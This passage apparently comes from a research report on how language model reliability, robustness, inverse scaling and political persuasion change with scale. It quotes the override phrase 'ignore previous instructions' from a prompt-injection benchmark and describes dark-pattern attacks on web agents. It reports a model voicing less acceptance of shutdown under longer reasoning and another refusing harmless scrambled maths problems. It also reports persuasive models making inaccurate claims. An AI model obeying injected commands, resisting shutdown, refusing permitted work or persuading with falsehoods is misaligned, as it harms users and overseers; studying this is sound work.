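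Later work has weakened this conclusion. The 50 versions of a problem are not independent tests, because if one version is hard for a model, the others probably are too. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the open models using a statistical method that gives each problem its own difficulty, and found a significant change in only eight. The new versions also contained larger numbers, which make the arithmetic harder. After accounting for this, the change was no longer significant in half of those eight models.

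The reanalysis doesn't show that the other twelve models were robust, because a real drop can fail a significance test, particularly with only 100 original problems. The reanalysis also covers a narrow range of sizes. All eight models with a significant change had about 9 billion parameters or fewer, but the largest open model in the original study had only 27 billion.

By 2026, the drop was small even for a relatively cheap model. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 1.3 percentage points on modified GSM-Symbolic problems when it reasoned in ordinary language. Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported much larger drops after adding an irrelevant clause to each problem. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) removed the added clauses that could reasonably affect the answer, and these drops nearly vanished.

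A change to a problem can also make the correct answer an unusual piece of text. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted that models trained to predict text would do worse when the correct output was improbable or the task was rare, and experiments on several models supported this. In one task, models had to decode a cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet. A shift of 13 is common on the internet and a shift of 12 is rare, although the decoding method is the same.

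*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of these tests on o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. o1 did about as well on the rare tasks as on the common ones, but many of its scores were close to 100%, which left little room for a difference. When the researchers made the sorting task harder by using words that all began with the same letter, o1 did worse at reverse alphabetical order than at ordinary alphabetical order. Its accuracy on the ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. OpenAI has not published o1's size, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement over earlier models came from scale and how much from the new training.

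Models still differ widely on harder problems. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) scrambled the text of problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 13 ways, such as reversing the order of the words or writing them in a zigzag across a grid. The prompt always explained how to undo the change. Average accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 53% for Nemotron-7B and 47% for Qwen3-30B. The models differ in training as well as size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. The researchers also counted any answer that reached 32,000 tokens as wrong, which may have penalised models that needed to reason for longer.

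Claude Opus 4.6's performance fell by 52%, mostly because it refused to process the text. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled problems as attempts to get around its safeguards.

In another experiment, the researchers put several unrelated, unscrambled problems in one prompt and scored only the answer to the last one. Every open model they tested, from 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, was less accurate when it had to solve other problems first.

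Larger models seem better at recovering from a mistake in the middle of a solution. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) tested this by inserting a mathematical error into the reasoning steps. Accuracy fell by 58% for Ministral 3B, 56% for Gemma 3 4B and 35% for Llama 3.1 8B, but by only 7% for GPT-5.2 and 3% for a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. These models come from different families and years, so newer training methods may account for part of the difference.

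### The reliability of AI agents

An AI agent works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a database, and any step can bring an unfamiliar input. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) studied how well agents cope with such inputs, testing 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5. The agents worked on 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve web browsing and handling files, and 26 tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent deals with a simulated airline customer.

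The researchers ran each task five times and also wrote five paraphrases of its instructions. In other runs, they made tools fail at random or changed the format of the data that the tools returned. They calculated twelve metrics in four groups. Three of the groups make up an overall reliability score:

- Consistency is how similar an agent's results, steps and costs are across repeated runs. For results, each task scores (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1.
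- Robustness is accuracy under the changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, up to a maximum of 1. An agent that falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9, and so does one that falls from 40% to 36%.
- Predictability is how well an agent's confidence matches its results. The agent states its confidence *c* after each task and scores 1 − (*c* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. At 90% confidence, it scores 0.99 if it succeeded and 0.19 if it failed.

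The fourth group, safety, measures how often agents break rules and how serious the violations are. Rabanser and colleagues report it separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

Over the 24 months, accuracy rose much more than overall reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Reliability improved in some ways, as newer agents stated more realistic confidence and broke fewer rules. But consistency remained low, and agents that could do a task often did not succeed on every attempt. Most agents, old and new, coped well with failing tools and changed formats, but many still did worse when the instructions were reworded.

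Calibration (the match between stated confidence and actual success), robustness and safety generally improved with model size, but smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. "Size" here probably means product tier, such as Claude Haiku or Claude Opus, rather than parameter count.

The overall score rose slowly partly because of how it is designed. Most models were already near the maximum on two of the three robustness metrics. The consistency formula also gives a score of 1 to an agent that always fails a task, but only 0.04 to one that succeeds three times out of five. A larger model that sometimes solves hard tasks can therefore look less consistent than a small one that never does. Sampling settings may also have mattered, because the researchers turned off random sampling where they could but could not do so for reasoning models.

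The inconsistency still matters in practice, because an agent that issues the correct refund four times out of five needs supervision, even if its predecessor never issued the correct one.

### Inputs built to mislead

Scale protects less dependably against deliberate attacks, which Rabanser and colleagues did not test, than against ordinary unfamiliar inputs, because an attacker can adapt to a model's weaknesses and keep trying until something works. Suppose 1% of possible tricks work on a model. An attacker who tries 300 of them at random has a 95% chance of finding one that works (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If only 0.1% work on a larger model, the attacker's chance drops to 26%, but 3,000 attempts bring it back to 95%, so making a model ten times as robust on average only makes the attacker do ten times as much work.

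Some theory supports the idea that size helps. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) analyses a simplified, linear version of the networks behind language models. The network learns a task from examples in its prompt, and an adversary may alter the task by a limited amount. The largest alteration that the network can withstand grows with the square root of its capacity, so a network with four times the capacity can withstand an alteration twice as large. Tests on 21 real models from five families showed broadly similar trends, with diminishing returns in very deep networks. It is unclear whether the result applies to the prompts that real attackers write.

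Models that handle harmless changes to a prompt well can still fail on hostile ones. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) tested four models, all small or no longer current, on 4,473 variations of the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic. The stronger models coped well with paraphrases, spelling mistakes and odd formatting. But when the prompt contained instructions that conflicted with the task, such as a false command from an administrator, all four fell below 80% of their normal accuracy at some level of severity.

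In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) found that larger models were more affected by dark patterns, page designs that steer people into choices they did not intend. A typical example is a pre-ticked box for premium shipping. They generated 600 web tasks that contained dark patterns and collected another 100 from real websites. An agent might have to buy a bouquet for under $30, and it could always do so without triggering the dark pattern. Leading agents completed nearly all the generated tasks when the researchers removed the dark patterns.

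The table shows results on the generated tasks with the dark patterns in place. An attempt can count in both columns, because an agent may buy the right flowers and also pay for the unwanted shipping.

| Agent | Completed the task | Triggered the dark pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion parameters | 11.7% | 38.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion parameters | 38.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 256 reasoning tokens | 16.4% | 37.6% |
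| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 16,384 reasoning tokens | 26.9% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4o | 19.6% | 78.5% |
| GPT-5 | 26.2% | 70.8% |
| Human participants | 81.0% | 31.0% |

The Qwen models had the same pretraining data, so comparing them shows the effect of size fairly well. The largest triggered dark patterns almost twice as often as the smallest. However, the smallest was so poor at using websites that in at least 49.8% of its attempts (100 − 11.7 − 38.5), it neither completed the task nor triggered the dark pattern. Its lower rate may therefore partly reflect a failure to reach the dark patterns, such as unwanted shipping at checkout.

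Among attempts that ended in at least one of the two outcomes, the dark pattern worked at least 77% of the time on the smallest model and at least 74% on the largest. The largest model may therefore be no easier to fool once it gets far enough to reach either outcome. Its user still faces more unwanted purchases because it reaches that point more often.

Longer reasoning had a similar effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash but not on OpenAI's o3, whose results stayed flat. In one task, the Gemini agent had to buy the best air fryer, and a pop-up advertised a particular one and said to hurry. With 256 reasoning tokens, the agent dismissed the pop-up as marketing and chose a different product. With about 16,000, it closed the pop-up but later treated it as a possible sign of quality and chose the advertised product. This example suggests that extra reasoning can make a model easier to fool, in addition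 to helping it get far enough to encounter the trap.

Newer models are not necessarily more susceptible to dark patterns. GPT-5 triggered somewhat fewer than GPT-4o, though still more than twice as many as the human participants. Cuvin and colleagues reduced the rate at which agents triggered dark patterns by an average of 12% by describing the patterns in the agents' instructions. Having a second model point out suspicious parts of each page reduced the rate by 28.6% and raised average task success from 23.4% to 58.3%.

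Agents sometimes failed even after recognising the trick. A website asked one agent whether it opposed "not allowing" the site to share personal information. The agent identified the double negative as deceptive, worked out that opposing this meant allowing the sharing, and still chose "yes". Cuvin and colleagues expect such errors to decline only as models become more capable.

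## Tasks on which larger models do worse

The larger agents in the last section triggered more dark patterns partly because they got further through each website. On some other tasks, larger models give more wrong answers even though every model attempts every question, a pattern researchers call inverse scaling. These tasks are exceptions to the claim that errors decrease with scale, although many of these trends later reversed.

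### TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) provided an early example. It tests models on 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a popular misconception. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, answered that you would have seven years of bad luck, while the smallest output only that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light.

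Lin and colleagues use the term "imitative falsehoods" for false answers that a model gives because they are common in its training text. For example, people often write that broken mirrors bring bad luck, so a model that gets better at predicting human text also gets better at predicting this superstition.

| GPT-3 parameters | True answers | True and informative | True but uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|
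| 350 million | 37.0% | 14.2% | 22.8% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 19.3% | 12.6% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 19.3% | 4.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 18.2% | 2.2% |

The whole decline comes from the last column, which is the second column minus the third. The test counts any answer that avoids a false statement as true, including "no comment" and irrelevant remarks. The smallest model did well mainly because it often failed to address the question. The largest model gave slightly more answers that were both true and useful, but also many more false ones.

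The choice of questions exaggerated the trend. Of the questions, 437 were left after Lin and colleagues removed those that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right. On the other 380, which were not filtered this way, the average truth score (from 0 to 1) fell from 0.38 for the smallest model to 0.26 for the 6.7-billion-parameter one, then rose to 0.28 for the largest. The decline also appeared in GPT-Neo/J, a model family not used in the filtering. Larger models did better when the researchers changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, so the wording style was probably not the cause of the decline.

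Factors other than size also mattered. A prompt that encouraged truthfulness raised the largest GPT-3 model's share of true answers from 20% to 58%, compared with 94% for a human participant. On a multiple-choice version of the test, newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, with better training or data, improved again at the largest sizes.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov et al., 2023) describes a public contest to find more such tasks. The contest offered a top prize of $100,000 and drew 99 entries, eleven of which won third prizes of $5,000 each. None won a larger prize, because no entrant made a strong enough case that the failure they found would have serious real-world consequences.

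The organisers tested the entries on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind that had used roughly 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations of training compute. Entrants had no access to some of these models, so they couldn't tailor their tasks to them. Human workers agreed with at least 98% of the official answers on every winning task. McKenzie and colleagues proposed four causes:

| Proposed cause | Winning tasks | Example of a failure |
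|---|---|---|
| Memorised text outweighs the prompt | Resisting Correction, Memo Trap, Redefine, Prompt Injection | The prompt redefines π as 462, but the model still gives 3 as its first digit |
| Imitation of human mistakes | Modus Tollens | The model rejects a valid logical argument that people often get wrong |
| An easier task distracts from the real one | Pattern Match Suppression, NeQA, Sig Figs, Into the Unknown | The model rounds to two decimal places instead of two significant figures |
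| Correct but misleading examples | Hindsight Neglect, Repetitive Algebra | The model judges a bet by its result |

Training models to follow instructions did not always help. In the Resisting Correction task, a model must copy a sentence exactly, including any mistakes. Accuracy fell more steeply with size in two model families trained this way to follow instructions.

Hindsight Neglect is a task on which a better model can get a lower score. The prompt contains ten solved examples, followed by a new question about whether David made the right decision when he played a game with a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5. David played and won $5.

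The expected value of the bet is 0.06 × $5 − 0.94 × $50 = −$46.70, so the answer is no. But in all ten examples, people who took good bets won and people who took bad bets lost, so judging a bet by its expected value and judging it by its result fit the examples equally well. On every test question, the two rules give different answers. A model that guesses scores about 50%, while one that has learned to judge by results scores 0%.

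The smallest models scored around 50%. Accuracy dropped below that at about 10²² operations, as models became good enough to pick up the wrong rule.

### U-shaped scaling

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim et al., 2022) tested Google's PaLM models, which have up to 540 billion parameters, on the eleven tasks. The largest was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. Only four tasks still showed inverse scaling: Redefine, Prompt Injection, Pattern Match Suppression and Into the Unknown. Accuracy rose with model size on Repetitive Algebra, while on the other six tasks it fell and then rose, a pattern called U-shaped scaling.

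That count overstates the recovery. On Resisting Correction, Memo Trap, NeQA and Modus Tollens, the largest PaLM model still did worse than the smallest. The clearest recoveries were on Hindsight Neglect and Sig Figs.

Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains an easier "distractor task". Small models can do neither task, so they guess. Medium-sized models can do only the distractor, which leads them to the wrong answer. Large models can ignore it and do the real task. With two possible answers, invented numbers might look like this:

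| Model | Guesses | Does the distractor task | Does the real task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Medium | 20% | 80% | 0% | 10% |
| Large | 0% | 10% | 90% | 90% |

If this explanation is right, accuracy should fall below chance before it recovers, and a hint about the real task should help models that can already do it. Consistent with this, adding one solved example to the prompt improved the largest PaLM model's performance on all four remaining tasks. Three of the trends became U-shaped and the fourth became flat. When the example also included written reasoning, accuracy on Modus Tollens was nearly perfect at every model size.

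The explanation does not predict whether performance will recover or at what model size. Wei and colleagues call it speculative and did not test it directly. It also fits some tasks poorly. In Redefine, the smallest models did better than chance, so they weren't guessing. In Modus Tollens, many small models scored near 100%, but the correct answer was always "yes", so a tendency to answer "yes" would have been enough to produce those scores.

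In the Prompt Injection task, a model had to copy or capitalise a sentence, even if the sentence contained a command such as "ignore previous instructions". In several model families, performance improved up to about 10²¹ operations, as models learned to copy, and then got worse as larger models started obeying the command. McKenzie and colleagues call this pattern inverted-U scaling.

Later models do well on most of the tasks. GPT-4 was nearly perfect on Modus Tollens and Repetitive Algebra. But it scored below chance on Memo Trap, and below every GPT-3 model. In this task, the model is told to end a familiar phrase in an unusual way, such as "absence makes the heart grow heavy", and the likely mistake is to write the usual ending, "fonder".

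*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele et al., 2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 on nine of the tasks. All three models scored above 98% on Modus Tollens, and most results on Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra were close to perfect. The contest data had been public for some time when these models came out in 2025, so they may have been trained on it.

### Small models ahead on ordinary benchmarks

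Recent studies have found inverse scaling on standard benchmarks too. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) tested 31 models on 1,485 problems in maths, science, reading and common sense. Models with up to 10 billion parameters beat those with more than 70 billion on 115 of the problems, scoring 66.1% against 41.5%. The larger models did better on 715 problems.

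Choosing the 115 problems after seeing the results inflates the small models' lead on them. Suppose 20 small models and 5 large ones all had the same 70% chance of solving any problem. By luck alone, the small models would have the higher average on more than 40% of the problems, and their lead on those problems would average about 20 percentage points. Significance tests on the chosen problems can't correct for this. A better design would choose the problems using half of the models and measure the lead with the other half.

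Hakim then tested whether large models failed because they wrote too much. Three small and four large models answered the 115 problems again, with a limit of 50 words for maths and 10 for reading comprehension.

| | Usual prompt | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Small models | 84.4% | 81.3% |
| Large models | 40.2% | 66.5% |
| Gap | 44.2 points | 14.8 points |

The large models overtook the small ones on the problems chosen from two benchmarks, but there were only 13 maths problems and 11 science problems. On reading comprehension, the small models' lead grew slightly. Asking for only the answer narrowed the overall gap to 7.8 points but made both groups less accurate, so some reasoning seems to help.

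Part of the improvement may also be due to chance. The problems were listed because the large models had failed them, and the models always chose their most probable next token, so the usual prompt would mostly reproduce those failures. Any new wording could turn some of them into correct answers by chance. However, the small models lost only 3 points under the new wording, which suggests that chance was not the whole explanation.

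Hakim calls the reduction in the gap an upper bound, because the selection favoured large models that tended to overthink. Two of the four models had 32 billion and 67 billion parameters, below the study's own cutoff for "large". The experiment also covered only the 115 problems, and short answers might make large models worse on the many problems where they were already ahead.

Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, tested whether larger models also do worse on some questions about images. They used 19 open models and compared each model only with others in its family. They counted a comparison as inverse scaling if the smaller model got at least five more questions right in a category of 20 or more questions. This happened in 375 of 10,434 comparisons (3.6%), while the larger model was ahead in 74.8%.

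Some gaps were large. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters scored 84% on jigsaw questions, while one with 30 billion scored 60%. But the larger model uses only 3 billion parameters for each token, so total size is a poor guide here. Excluding all models that use only some of their parameters for each token still left 193 cases in which a larger model did worse. Comparing only the smallest and largest models in each family left 9 cases out of 666 comparisons, so most cases are local dips rather than declines across the whole range of sizes.

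Another weakness is that these 375 cases were selected after the results were known. Only 133 were statistically significant at the 0.05 level, even without correcting for the thousands of comparisons.

Saxena and colleagues then asked both models in each case to reason step by step. The smaller model's median lead fell from 8 questions to 0, but it still led by at least 5 in 96 cases. The larger model correctly answered 43.5% of the questions that only the smaller model had got right before. The larger model's better reasoning explains only part of the change, because the smaller model became less accurate in 251 cases. The smaller model kept its lead far more often on tests of visual perception than on university-level questions, which suggests that writing out the reasoning does little to help a model that has misread the image.

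### More reasoning time

A model of fixed size can also do worse when it reasons for longer. Gema and colleagues studied this in nine reasoning models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen. In their simplest task, the model reads that you have an apple and an orange, along with some irrelevant probability puzzles or computer code, and must answer how many fruits you have, which is always two.

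They varied reasoning length in two ways. In the controlled version, they told the model how much to reason. In the natural version, the model answered each question five times at whatever length it chose, and they compared its shorter attempts with its longer ones. They identified five types of failure:

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Distraction by irrelevant details | Claude Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% on the fruit task with added puzzles |
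| Applying a familiar solution to a different problem | o3 did poorly on trivial questions worded like famous paradoxes |
| Reliance on plausible but weak clues | When predicting students' grades, Claude Opus 4 gave less weight to study hours and more to sleep and stress |
| Loss of focus in long deductions | All nine models did worse on their longer natural attempts at logic-grid puzzles |
| More expressions of self-preservation | The share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47% |

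Results varied widely between models. In the controlled version of the fruit task with added puzzles, all three Claude models got worse with longer reasoning, o3 stayed almost perfect, and two Qwen models improved. Solved examples removed the decline on the grades task for every model except o3-mini. Most of the other safety questions showed little or no trend, and o3 became slightly more willing to accept being switched off.

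The natural comparisons are weaker evidence that long reasoning causes errors, because an error can also cause long reasoning. A model that makes a wrong deduction may run into a contradiction and keep writing to resolve it. On the logic puzzles, four of the nine models improved when Gema and colleagues told them to reason for longer. The section "Random and systematic error" returns to the link between reasoning length and inconsistent answers.

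Failures from model size also seem to differ from those caused by longer reasoning. On the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks, longer reasoning mostly improved accuracy or left it unchanged. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that longer reasoning often doesn't help on questions that depend on factual knowledge.

Training can reverse this kind of decline. In *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025), a model that answers questions about sound became much less accurate when it reasoned for longer. After training that rewarded the quality of its reasoning as well as its answers, its accuracy rose with reasoning length to a peak of about 77%.

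### Extrapolating a trend

A trend that holds at every size tested can reverse at the next one. Accuracy on the Hindsight Neglect task fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and fell again with GPT-3.5. Extrapolating from those four results would have predicted failure for GPT-4, but it scored 100%. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, and training methods may explain some of the improvement.

Lin and colleagues extended a straight line through the TruthfulQA results of three sizes of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. On that line, a model with 10²⁰ parameters would score only 48% on the multiple-choice version, compared with 95% for humans. They expected faster progress in practice and warned against drawing strong conclusions from three points.

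Good trends can also reverse, as happened on the Prompt Injection task. A falling error rate may start to rise, and a growing strategic capability may level off. Fitting a more flexible curve doesn't reliably predict these changes, because results from before a turning point may contain no sign of it.

Knowing why a trend occurs is more useful than knowing only that it occurs. If larger models fail because they have learned the wrong rule from the prompt, researchers can add an example that rules it out and see whether accuracy recovers. If it does, as it did for the largest PaLM model, the original trend depended on the prompt as well as the model's size. If models fail because they lack information, such as a birthday that never appeared in the training text, there is less reason to expect a larger model to recover.

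## Persuasion

Persuasion is a strategic capability, and researchers measure it by its effect on people because, unlike the mistakes discussed so far, it can't be scored against correct answers. Some participants read a message or have a conversation in which a model argues for a political statement, while a control group does not. Afterward, all participants rate their agreement with the statement from 0 to 100. The persuasive effect is the average rating of those who saw the model's arguments minus the control group's average, in percentage points.

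Suppose agreement starts at 50 in both groups, then rises to 60 in the persuaded group and 51 in the control group. The effect is 9 points, because agreement would have risen by a point anyway. Everyone may have moved a little, or a few people may have moved a long way, so the effect doesn't mean that 9% of people changed sides.

In these experiments, researchers instruct the models to persuade, so the results measure capability. They provide little evidence about propensity because earlier experiments did not track how often models resort to manipulation, as *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes.

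Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, led most of the studies in this section. Many of the same people worked on them, so they are not fully independent of each other.

### Single messages

In spring 2024, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested whether larger models write more persuasive messages. They reported the results in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024) and published a revised version, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, in 2025.

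In the experiment, 24 language models wrote arguments of about 200 words on ten US policy issues, such as abolishing the electoral college. The models ranged from one with 70 million parameters to the leading commercial models of the time, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo. All 22 open models received the same post-training, so that differences between them would mostly reflect size. 25,982 Americans gave their opinion on an issue, most of them after reading one argument.

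A message from a model of average size in the sample (about 38 billion parameters) moved opinion by 5.8 points. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 2.9 points. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo were not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters.

Future returns may be smaller still. In the revised version, an S-shaped curve that flattens at large sizes fitted only slightly better than the logarithmic one, with an average error of 1.40 points rather than 1.47 in predicting a model left out of the fit. For a model with 100 times as many parameters as the team assumed for the largest models in the sample, the S-shaped curve predicts a gain of only 1.25 points, while a logarithmic trend of 2.9 points per tenfold increase predicts 5.8.

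Much of the trend may come from small models failing at the assignment. The researchers gave each message one point for readable English, one for staying on topic and one for arguing the correct side. Models that averaged two points or less were not persuasive. After adjusting for this score, the researchers found no significant relation between size and persuasion. The leading models already had perfect scores, so they could not become more persuasive by raising them. However, the evidence is only a correlation, and the score may reflect some other skill that also improves with size.

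### Conversations

In a conversation, a model has more opportunity to use its abilities because it can respond to a person's objections. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., *Science*, 2025) studied conversations in three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political positions. In each conversation, the model argued for an assigned position using one of eight strategies picked at random. Participants had to take at least two turns and could take up to ten. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

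Reading a message written by GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 6.9 points, and talking to the model moved it by 3.6 points more. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study, had found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one.

The models in the *Science* study differed in pretraining compute by a factor of more than 10,000. Hackenburg and colleagues gave one group of open models identical post-training, while the other group had their developers' own post-training.

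| Models | Points added by ten times the compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Identical post-training | 1.83 | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Developers' own post-training | 0.32 | −1.18 to 1.85 |

The middle row is the best evidence on scale. It shows the persuasive effect rising steadily with the logarithm of compute. A more flexible curve did not predict the results significantly better, so there was no clear sign of levelling off. But the gains are modest. The leading models had an average effect of 10.6 points, and on this trend ten times the compute would raise it to about 12.2.

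The last row is harder to interpret. Its wide interval includes both no effect and an effect as large as the middle row's, although a direct test found that the two slopes differed. Differences in post-training may hide the effect of size among these models. The researchers also had to use outside estimates of compute for the closed models, and based the GPT-4.5 estimate partly on comments by industry insiders.

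Two versions of GPT-4o show how much post-training can matter. Hackenburg and colleagues assumed that both were the same size, but in a direct comparison, the March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version. The trend across all models predicts a gain of 3.19 points from a hundredfold increase in compute. The newer GPT-4o was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were probably much larger.

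Two versions of one model, separated by seven months of updates, had effects of 11.76 and 8.62 points relative to the control group, a difference of 3.14 points. The steeper trend for models with identical post-training predicts a gain of 3.66 points from a hundredfold increase in compute. Post-training therefore achieved about as much as a hundredfold increase in compute, but not clearly more.

### Making a small model more persuasive

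Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make models more persuasive. In one method, they trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This added only 0.26 points, which could be due to chance.

The other method used a reward model, a second model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a possible reply would change a person's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect.

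For two open Llama models, with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, using the reward model to choose among replies added an average of 2.32 points to a baseline of 7.3. Hackenburg and colleagues report in the preprint that it raised the smaller model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, making that model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The larger Llama had used about 50 times as much compute, which would add about 3.1 points at a rate of 1.83 points per tenfold increase. The smaller model gained nearly that much from the reward model.

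This result suggests that limiting access to the largest models would not prevent others from building persuasive models. However, only the model writing the replies was small. The reward model was a version of GPT-4o, so someone who wanted to run the whole system on a laptop would need a smaller reward model, which might work less well.

The method helped the developers' own models much less, adding an average of 0.63 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write similar replies each time, which leaves the reward model less variety to choose from.

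### Facts and speed

Telling a model to use facts and evidence was the most persuasive of the eight strategies, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be persuasive. Appealing to the listener's moral values and deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views, both did worse than the basic instruction. Giving a model personal information about the participant added only 0.43 points on average.

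Hackenburg and colleagues propose that models persuade mainly by making many factual claims. They used GPT-4o to count the checkable claims in over 91,000 conversations, and on a sample, its counts agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion across all experimental conditions, and 75% among the developers' own models.

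Because the researchers assigned strategies at random, the strategies caused the differences in persuasion. But a strategy changes more than the number of claims, so the claims themselves may not be the cause. With the Llama models, the reward model raised persuasion by 2.32 points but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. Even if each claim added 0.30 points, the extra claims would account for only about 0.35 points of the gain, so the reward model probably also selected replies for other qualities.

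Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that telling models to use information made some more persuasive and others less. In two experiments with 19,145 participants, they compared this instruction with a plain instruction to persuade and measured the share of participants who ended up on the model's side. In the second experiment, the information instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. GPT-4.1 was also less persuasive with this instruction in the first experiment. Averaged over all models, the instruction made no clear difference.

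Chen and colleagues also had a model rate how strongly each conversation relied on ten strategies. Urging people to act was most strongly related to how far their opinions moved, while citing sources and numbers was almost unrelated. This is weaker evidence than randomly assigning the strategies would give, because a model may start suggesting actions once the person already agrees. The ratings also measured how prominent the evidence was rather than how many claims the model made.

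Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation more directly in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, with human persuaders who competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The human persuaders included debaters, four of whom were world champions, and canvassers from a fundraising company. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a model.

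| Persuader | Effect in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |
| AI models at human length and speed | about 10 |

The models' main advantage seems to be how much they can write. They typically replied within a second with 294 words, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the models to about the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models did no better than the coached debaters (difference of 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6).

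The limit changed both length and delay and also made the conversations less enjoyable, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of claims. Participants' ratings of how much they learned and how strong the arguments were fell about twice as much as their ratings of enjoyment, which fits the explanation.

If language models' main advantage over human experts is speed, that advantage does not come from scale, because small models also write quickly. A larger model may still fit more relevant points into the same number of words.

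Chen and colleagues found that AI was also more persuasive than professional campaign material. Talking to a model from mid-2025 raised support for in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20.3 points, while a video made by a human advocate raised it by 13.5. Claude models were the most persuasive overall and Grok 4 the least. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, using Claude 3.5, found no significant difference between AI and campaign advertisements. This suggests that models have become more persuasive over time, though not necessarily because of scale.

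### Persuasion and accuracy

Many of the claims that models use to persuade people are inaccurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate 466,769 claims, and it judged 81% of them accurate. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. This figure is a percentage of the claims a model chose to make, unlike the hallucination rates in the "Hallucination" section.

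Among models with identical post-training, larger ones were reliably more accurate as well as more persuasive, which is consistent with the claim under test. This pattern did not hold among models post-trained by their developers. In one experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same share as for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. The share was about 13 percentage points lower for GPT-3.5, which was released more than two years before GPT-4.5.

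Several changes that made a model more persuasive also made it less accurate:

| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of the older one | +3.50 points | −12.53 points |
| Reward model added to the Llama models | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |
| Llama models trained to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.26 points (may be chance) | +4.89 points |

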